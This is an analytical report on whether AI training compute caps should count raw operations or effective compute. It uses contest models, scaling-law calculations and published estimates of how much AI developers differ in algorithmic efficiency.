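# Capping Raw or Effective Training Compute When AI Developers Differ in Algorithmic Efficiency

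## Compute caps, algorithmic efficiency and the race between developers

A compute cap limits the amount of computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Proponents mostly want to slow the development of the most capable systems, and they usually measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. Suppose a cap limits two developers to 10^25 operations each, and one has training algorithms that are twice as efficient. To match that developer's model, the other would need 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice what the cap allows.

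This may be a minor flaw or may defeat the purpose of the cap, depending on how much developers differ in algorithmic efficiency and how each responds.

### Operations, efficiency and effective compute

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numeric values that determine its behaviour, as the computer processes data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Most are floating-point operations, abbreviated FLOP. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week, even if they all ran at top speed throughout.

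Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given number of operations, relative to some reference training method. Better model architectures and training procedures raise it, so a given level of capability takes fewer operations than it used to.

Effective compute is raw operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Heim and Koessler explain it as the training compute that a developer would have needed for the same performance if algorithms had not improved. It is always relative to a reference model and a measure of performance. "Four times the effective compute of GPT-4" means little without specifying whether the comparison uses GPT-4's prediction error or its score on some test, and "twice as efficient" in the example above also depends on this choice.

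A cap can limit either raw or effective compute. A raw cap allows every developer the same number of operations, while an effective cap allows fewer to developers with more efficient algorithms. In the example, an effective cap of 10^25 would limit the developer with the better algorithms to 5 × 10^24 operations and its rival to 10^25.

### The race as a contest in which everyone pays

A developer that pays for an enormous training run and then comes second does not get its money back. Economists who model the race therefore treat it as a contest. Each developer chooses an effort and pays for it whether or not it wins, unlike bidders in an ordinary auction, who pay only if they win. The efforts determine who gets the prize, which is the value of winning, measured in the same units as the cost of compute.

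Effective compute is the natural measure of an AI developer's effort, because it makes one model better than another. But developers pay for raw operations, so a developer with twice the algorithmic efficiency pays half as much for the same effort.

Contest models differ in how effort determines the winner. In an all-pay contest, the developer that puts in the most effort always wins. In a lottery contest, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one developer puts in six units and the other four, the first is certain to win the all-pay contest but has a 60 percent chance of winning the lottery. The all-pay model suits a race in which a slight lead in capability is enough to win the whole prize, while the lottery model suits one in which luck, timing and product design also matter.

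Both traditions appear in work on AI. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, used an all-pay model to study how public policy could address an arms race for human-level AI. The leading example in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is closer to the lottery. Two firms divide a prize, and each firm's share rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Real developers that finish second still sell their models, so the all-pay contest probably exaggerates the value of a small lead, though it remains useful as the extreme case.

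The argument for capping effort is easiest to see in the lottery. Two identical developers that spend the same amount have even odds. If both double their spending, the odds stay even, but each has paid twice as much. Neither can safely cut back alone. A cap that binds both saves them money without changing the odds. It should also make the race more equal, at least in spending, since the richest developer cannot spend beyond the limit.

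Most advocates care more about speed than about wasted money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the companies get through this period in 18 months if they race. If they follow a common rule on the share of compute that goes to capability research, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the same restraint, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

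Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 percent from a worked scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose the assumed level of research. The model therefore shows how much a common rule could change if competition drives developers this hard, but it offers no independent evidence that competition does so.

Fudenberg and Koh add a condition under which developers would want the limit themselves. When the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from the next advance, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. When the risk is relatively low, each keeps going whatever its rival does, and somebody would have to impose the cap against the firms' wishes. They open with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both favoured a slowdown provided all competitors joined it.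 Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Neither model covers the problem in the opening example. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same payoffs and the same rate of progress. Under Gan's common rule, all the companies finish at the same time, so no company's odds of winning the prize change. An equal cap limits identical developers equally whether it counts raw or effective compute, but when their algorithms differ, the choice of measure also determines who gains.

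### A cap forbids, a threshold triggers duties

Compute thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP already appear in law, but they trigger duties rather than cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but a developer that meets these duties may train at any scale. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, similarly attached reporting duties to 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely, and they argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take.

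The current American dispute is also about a threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a draft bill that would class models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He says the threshold would burden small companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he puts today's leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher.

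Differences in algorithmic efficiency do limited damage to a compute threshold. An efficient developer may train a capable model below the threshold and avoid some scrutiny. Under a compute cap, the same differences can determine which developer wins the race.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four would cap training compute by making training illegal above a specified number of operations. The four are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Three of them also set a lower threshold, above which training would need a licence or be monitored.

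| Proposal | Prohibition above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The prohibitions range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If Sacks's estimate is about right, a cap of 10^27 would hold new training runs near their present size, and a cap of 10^24 would shrink them to a thousandth of it. Some openly available models already exceeded the lowest limit when it was proposed. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

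All four proposals count raw operations. There are good practical reasons for this. A developer knows the number before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning how the algorithms work. Effective compute depends on the performance of the finished model. (One proposal for an effective cap would drop the counting of operations and set a limit on log-perplexity, a model's average prediction error on held-out text.)

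Scher and colleagues, in a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that models trained at their limit by the time an agreement takes effect will be more capable, perhaps much more, than models of that size in 2025. They therefore pair the raw compute cap with a ban on certain research into algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude instead that the limit would have to come down over time. Both proposals treat algorithmic efficiency as improving for all developers alike. Neither addresses a gap in efficiency between developers on the day the cap begins, which a perfectly effective research ban would preserve.

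### No cap in force by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have put either kind of cap into force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large technology companies signed on 29 September, commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Gan notes that it does not address the speed of development. The milestones the companies and the administration announced on 3 December concern auditors, monitoring teams and board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

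Stronger measures are still proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to suspend advanced AI development until regulators have set safety requirements, and to ban superintelligence permanently. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January. Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November. The summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor, but no cap on training operations.

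The nearest thing to a binding limit on raw compute is an American export rule. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will supply more than 12,000,000 units of "Total Processing Performance", a measure of chip capacity, to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). The rule covers hardware but does not limit individual training runs. It also deliberately restricts only one side of a rivalry, so it gives little guidance on how a cap on both sides would affect a race.

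### Money and algorithms

A developer can be ahead because it can pay for more operations or because it uses each one more efficiently. Here, "leader" means the developer with the higher algorithmic efficiency, even if the other developer, the "laggard", is richer. The efficiency ratio, *a*, is the leader's efficiency divided by the laggard's.

Suppose a rich laggard can afford 4 × 10^25 operations, and a poorer leader can afford 10^25 but has algorithms that are twice as efficient. If each trains the largest model its budget and the rules allow, their effective compute, measured against the laggard's algorithms, is as follows.

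| Rule | Rich laggard | Poorer leader |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Raw cap of 10^25 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Effective cap of 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

Without a cap, the laggard's greater spending puts it ahead by two to one. The raw cap reverses the order, raising the leader's chance of winning from one third to two thirds in a lottery contest and from zero to 100% in an all-pay contest. The effective cap leaves the two developers level.

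A limit on how companies divide their compute would preserve the advantages of having more chips and better algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might have to devote 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. It lists equal application to all frontier companies as an advantage of compute-based rules. But a rule on shares cuts every company's effort in proportion, so a company with more chips would still have more compute for improving its models, and one with better algorithms would still get more out of the same compute.

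If both developers train up to the limit and change nothing else, as in the table, a raw cap removes the advantage of having more money, and an effective cap also removes the advantage of having better algorithms. In practice, developers decide how much to spend based on the prize and on each other's behavior. A laggard that cannot win an all-pay contest has little reason to enter it. A rich laggard that may not buy more operations can hire researchers to try to close the algorithmic gap, which makes money an advantage again. The advantages each cap removes therefore depend on how developers adjust to it.

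## How effective compute is calculated

The examples so far assumed that the leader's algorithms were twice as efficient. To measure the relative efficiency of real training methods, researchers compare how many operations each method needs to reach the same performance. They usually measure performance by log-perplexity, which most papers call the loss. The loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next.

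### Reading compute off a loss curve

Loss falls in a regular way as a developer scales up a single training method. To a good approximation,

L(C) = E + B·C^(−α)

where C is the number of operations. E is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however much compute goes into training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible loss. B sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks.

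To measure a new method, researchers first choose a reference method, train a series of models with it at different sizes, and fit E, B and α to the results. Then they train a model with the new method and measure its loss, L, on the same held-out text. Solving the reference curve for compute gives the number of operations the reference method would have needed for that loss:

C_ref = (B / (L − E))^(1/α)

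The new model's effective compute, C_ref, is the number of operations the reference method would need to reach the same loss. Dividing C_ref by the number of operations used to train the new model gives the new method's efficiency. If the new method reaches a loss with 10^25 operations and the reference method needs 3 × 10^25 to reach the same loss, the new method has an efficiency of 3.

An effective-compute figure can rest on a tiny difference in loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) restates a curve from the "Chinchilla" study of language-model training (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) as C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5. On this curve, 10^25 operations give a loss of about 1.845 and 3 × 10^25 give about 1.821. A method three times as efficient as the reference would therefore lower the loss at 10^25 operations by 0.024, or a little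 over 1 percent.

Researchers do not know the irreducible loss, E, precisely. A later fit to the same data put it at 1.8 instead of 1.69. That difference of 0.11 hardly matters in a small run, where the reducible loss is 2 or 3, but at 10^25 operations it is most of the reducible loss. A new fit also changes the parameters B and α, which offsets part of the error, but an efficiency figure for a very large run is still only as accurate as the reference curve at that scale.

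Researchers call the ratio of the two amounts of compute the compute-equivalent gain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, who applied it to improvements that developers add after the main training run.

### Estimates from benchmarks and from single changes

The idea of comparing compute at equal performance predates the term "effective compute". In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, as a fixed target. By 2019 developers could reach that accuracy with one forty-fourth of AlexNet's training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues report.

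Comparing two training methods by their loss curves requires training models with both. An AI company can do this for its own successive methods, but outsiders comparing companies usually have only published test scores and rough estimates of training compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, to fit one capability score to each model and one difficulty score to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50 percent on it. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

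To turn capability into compute, they assumed that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k·ln(C) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If two models use the same compute but their values of b differ by Δb, their efficiency ratio is e^(Δb/k).

The weak point of this calculation is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from families of Llama models that Meta trained with the same recipe at several sizes. They got 0.20 from Llama 2 and 0.12 from Llama 3.1, and could not explain the difference. If one developer leads another by 0.2 capability units (about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5) at equal compute, its efficiency ratio is 2.7 with the Llama 2 value of k and 5.3 with the Llama 3.1 value.

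A third approach changes only one component of a training method and counts the operations needed to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several widely used techniques and found that most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but a model with all the techniques improved only 7.9-fold. An outsider therefore cannot work out a developer's efficiency by listing its techniques and multiplying their published gains.

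These ratios also count better data as better algorithmic efficiency unless researchers train both methods on the same data. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues from experience, without detailed measurements, that data accounts for a large fraction of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds this plausible, especially for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability for about 3 percent of its training compute. The calculation makes such a model look very efficient because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their main estimate for this reason.

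### Why efficiency is not one number

An efficiency of 3 at 10^25 operations need not be 3 at 10^24. Suppose the leader's reducible loss is B1·C^(−α1) and the laggard's is B2·C^(−α2). Both developers test their models on the same text, so E is the same for both and drops out. The laggard matches a leader that used C operations when it uses C′, where

B2·C′^(−α2) = B1·C^(−α1)

Solving for C′ gives

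C′ = (B2/B1)^(1/α2) · C^(α1/α2)

and dividing by C gives the efficiency ratio:

a(C) = (B2/B1)^(1/α2) · C^(α1/α2 − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the ratio is the same at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two developers' reducible losses are parallel lines, and the horizontal distance between them is the leader's advantage. If α1 is greater than α2, the leader's line is steeper and the distance widens as compute grows. An improvement that makes the line steeper is called scale-dependent.

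Even a small difference in exponents matters. If α1/α2 were 1.1, a value chosen for illustration, the ratio would grow in proportion to C^0.1, or 1.26-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. A leader that is twice as efficient at 10^24 operations would be four times as efficient at 10^27. Those are the lowest and highest thresholds for prohibition in the four raw-cap proposals, so the level of the cap would affect how far ahead the leader is.

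### Evidence from small training runs

The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained three kinds of language model on the same web text. The first was a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The second was a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to their early forms. The third was an LSTM, a type of network common in language processing before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design and assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9.

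The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017 gave an advantage of about 77-fold. With these exponents, the formula for a(C) implies that the advantage grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

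Few developers today compete against anyone using an LSTM, so the comparison between the two Transformers is closer to the differences between current competitors. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two Transformers had nearly identical exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. If that difference is real and persists at larger scales, the gap would still grow about 1.1-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

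Gains can also depend on scale when the architecture stays the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. The Chinchilla study later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that puts the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule at a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and about 7 at 10^23. A developer that was slow to switch would hardly have noticed the difference in small experiments.

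An earlier study estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. When they extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the gain rose to 3,360-fold, mostly from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

That extrapolation extends to about 65,000 times the compute of the largest Transformer run, which took about 2 × 10^17 operations at 40 tokens (units of text) per parameter and the usual six operations per parameter per token. When the researchers varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They acknowledge that better tuning might have improved the LSTM's curve. Epoch AI called the extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper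 heroic, and pointed out that scale-dependence might vary with scale. The experiments make it likely that some gains grow with compute, but they cannot establish an efficiency ratio for models near a cap of 10^25 operations.

Sanderson and colleagues tested individual techniques at two model sizes with nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training models like GPT-2. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and recorded the loss of an unmodified baseline. They calculated the gain by dividing the baseline's number of steps by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they used the modified model's best loss as the target. They expected the first three techniques in the table to help equally at any scale, and multi-query and sparse attention to help more at larger scales.

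| Technique | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention improved with model size, from harmful to roughly neutral, but the combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent techniques fell by almost half. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps, so by the paper's own method their gains should be at least 1. The experiment used only two model sizes and short runs, so it is weak evidence of how any of these techniques would behave in a frontier model.

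For current developers, the most relevant case may be the mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model is active for each token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and assumed a constant twofold gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a scaling law in which the advantage over ordinary "dense" models grows with compute, and predicted that it could exceed sevenfold at 10^22 operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that estimates a twentyfold gain at only 10^20 operations. The two studies' estimates differ widely, but both found that the gain grows with compute.

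Some gains are larger at small amounts of compute. Forethought also describes a paper on data filtering, which means removing poor text before training. Filtering helped at small amounts of compute but helped less as compute grew, and with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. A developer whose lead came from filtering would be further ahead under a low cap than under a high one.

The distortion from scale-dependence also depends on which runs a company compares. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the efficiency gain is about 3.3. If the company also trains a model with its 2026 algorithms and only 10^25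 operations, and the 2025 algorithms could match that one with 2.5 × 10^25, the gain measured at this smaller scale is 2.5.

Davidson wants to know whether AI systems that automate AI research could make explosive progress on a fixed stock of hardware. The right figure for that question is 2.5, because compute would not grow between the two models. He guesses that companies remeasure every few months, which would keep the distortion small, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check this. A raw cap also keeps compute fixed, at least for the largest runs. If the cap were set at 10^25 operations, the relevant gain would again be 2.5.

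### What a rule would have to specify

A legal limit on effective compute would have to specify a reference method, because the measured gap between developers depends on it. Suppose the leader's reducible loss is 10 percent below the laggard's. The leader then has 3.1 times as much effective compute using the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the modern Transformer, but 4.8 times as much using their exponent for the LSTM. The choice can also affect whether efficiency appears to improve over time. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models and assume a constant twofold gain over dense Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays constant when measured against dense Transformers.

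This problem affects an effective cap less than it affects the ratio. Once a rule fixes the reference curve, a cap of c corresponds to a single loss, E + B·c^(−α), and no developer may go below it. Two developers that train up to the cap reach the same loss whichever reference the rule uses. But the reference determines how strict the cap is. A cap of 10^25 would stop developers at a much weaker model if the reference were an LSTM than if it were a modern Transformer.

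The scale at which a regulator measures the efficiency ratio matters if it converts an effective cap into an allowance of raw operations. In the earlier example, the leader is twice as efficient as the laggard at 10^24 operations, and the exponent ratio is 1.1. A regulator that measured the efficiency ratio at 10^24 and wanted an effective cap of 10^27, with the laggard's method as the reference, would allow the leader 5 × 10^26 operations. But at 5 × 10^26 operations the leader is about 3.7 times as efficient, so its effective compute would be nearly twice the cap. The correct allowance is the value of C for which C·a(C) = 10^27, or about 2.8 × 10^26 operations.

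Finally, the rule requires a measure of capability, and loss doesn't capture much of what developers now compete on. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but their loss curves do not measure this gain. According to Forethought, nobody has produced a clean curve relating compute to the gain from this kind of training. Benchmarks capture the gain, but the result depends on which tests are chosen. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than would be expected from their overall capability score. A cap based on the programming test would therefore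 allow Anthropic fewer operations than one based on the image test, even if the company trained its models in the same way.

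## How far developers differ in algorithmic efficiency

No AI company publishes its algorithmic efficiency relative to a competitor's. Outsiders estimate the efficiency ratio, *a*, either by comparing many models statistically or by finding pairs of models with similar capability but different training compute. Both methods depend on estimates of training compute, and estimates from serious sources can differ by more than a factor of ten for the same model.

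### A comparison of 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The data include each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 770 of the leaderboard's models draw on just 211 base models, so much of the sample consists of fine-tuned variants of existing models.

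Their regression is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = β0 + β·log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

where s is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score. The period term δ captures progress that all developers share. The developer term ν is how much better a company's models score than their compute and date would predict, and ε is what remains for the individual model. The fitted β is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789.

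As in the method of Ho and colleagues, the efficiency ratio follows from the difference between two developers divided by the slope:

a = 10^((ν1 − ν2)/β)

OpenAI's term is 0.805 and Anthropic's is 0.740, which gives OpenAI an efficiency ratio of 1.2 over Anthropic.

The paper's largest figure for the spread between firms is 61. That is the advantage of Nvidia and Microsoft over a group of small developers, so it greatly exaggerates the gaps between leading companies. On the same scale 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, gets 23, xAI 13, OpenAI 10, Anthropic 9, Alibaba's Qwen team 7, Google 6, Meta 5 and DeepSeek 2.3. The paper also fits the regression to the 61 larger models from major developers alone. The coefficients of the two regressions give these ratios:

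| Efficiency ratio | All 809 models | 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Anthropic | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI to Google | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| xAI to Google | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI to DeepSeek | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI to Meta | 2.2 | 31 |

Most ratios are higher for the larger models, partly because β falls to 0.467 for them. Extra compute then raises the score less, so a given difference in score corresponds to more compute.

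None of these ratios is precise. OpenAI's term in the full sample has a standard error of 0.692. Even if β were known exactly, the 95 percent interval for OpenAI's efficiency would run from 0.2 to about 550 times that of the small developers. The ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic may be more certain than either company's own figure, because an error in β would shift both in the same direction.

Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. After removing the developer and period effects, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a normal distribution, half of all pairs of models from the same developer and period would differ by more than fourfold. On a test of competition mathematics, the gap between the percentiles is 186-fold.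 Some of this variation comes from specialization, and some surely comes from errors in the compute figures. A company training up to a cap would presumably use its best method, so its average efficiency over several years of releases is only a rough guide to its efficiency under the cap.

### Why compute explains so much at the frontier

According to the paper's abstract, training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier. The detailed figures are 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores, developer effects 14 percent, and shared progress about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution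 over every order in which the factors could be added to the regression. The introduction gives the developer share as 14 to 18 percent, but the results include a subsample where it reaches 34 percent.

Algorithmic efficiency would matter under a raw cap even if companies owed nearly all their past progress to compute. Compute explains so much of the progress at the frontier because the top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold in the data, and a raw cap would remove that variation. If two companies trained up to the same limit, only their developer and model effects would separate them, so an efficiency ratio of 5 would be decisive.

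The 88 percent also depends on a guess about the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes such estimates. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for xAI's later model Grok 4, and that figure is itself labelled speculative. Log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute a rise of 2.9 to compute, partly offset by other factors. If GPT-4.5's true compute were a tenth of the estimate, compute would account for a rise of 2.1 at the same β.

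Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models that relied on LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, and they report that scale still dominates. But the figures in their breakdown of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 are inconsistent. The four components add up to 1.2, the printed total is 2.5, and the two test scores imply a rise of 1.8.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is a more serious problem. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the paper puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 operations, or about 6 × 10^25. That matches a calculation with all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and only 37 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. With that lower figure and the same β, compute would explain about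 0.55 of the 1.8, less than a third.

DeepSeek's cost claim also supports the lower figure. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the same figure for R1 and says DeepSeek used about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $5.6 million buys 2.8 million chip-hours. Even if every chip ran at its top 8-bit speed throughout, that would be only about 2 × 10^25 operations. The $5.6 million excludes earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases, so it is not the full cost of developing the model.

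DeepSeek is therefore probably much more efficient than its factor of 2.3 implies. Correcting V3's compute would raise the model's measured efficiency about 16-fold. If the same correction applied to all of DeepSeek's models in the sample, it would more than cancel OpenAI's estimated 4.6-fold advantage.

### Pairs of models with similar capability

Epoch AI publishes compute estimates beside models' scores on its Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the capability score that Ho and colleagues developed. Epoch labels each estimate by how confident it is in the figure. Some models with similar scores took very different amounts of compute.

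| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek, May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
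| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, but it had three more months to do so, and algorithmic efficiency was improving across the industry. Mertens and colleagues estimate that this shared progress was 7.5-fold between their first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year on average, although their regression finds no further gain after the middle period. At the average rate, three months of shared progress would improve efficiency about 1.4-fold. Adjusting for this reduces DeepSeek's efficiency advantage over Anthropic from about 8-fold to about 6-fold.

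Grok 4 makes every other model look efficient. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with a factor of 86 less compute, or a little over 40 after the same allowance for its later release. GPT-5 came out within a month of Grok 4 and scored higher with less than a seventh of its compute. But two of these three compute figures are speculative, and Epoch AI itself suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The regression ranks xAI slightly above OpenAI, so the two sources disagree even about which company is ahead. (The regression covers earlier models, excludes reasoning models and relies on outside guesses for xAI's compute.)

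Choosing pairs this way also exaggerates the gaps. If an estimate of a model's compute is too high, the model looks less efficient than it is and is more likely to be picked as an example of inefficiency. It is safer to compare developers that used nearly equal compute and published enough detail for outsiders to estimate it.

Three Chinese developers have trained models at nearly the same scale, as companies under a binding raw cap would. In late 2025 Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai each released an open model trained with between 4.2 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^24 operations, according to Epoch AI. On this index, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored 144.6. The two slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated from Llama models imply that doubling compute adds about 3.2 or 1.9 points. The efficiency ratio between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring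 developers is then between about 1.6 and 2. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the true ratio could be 1 or well above 2, but there is no sign of a large gap.

Companies can test their own methods against each other instead of guessing how efficient they are. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that its new pretraining method reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, a model from April 2025, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta based the comparison on a scaling law fitted to a series of small models. The announcement also claims that the new method is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but gives no ratio.

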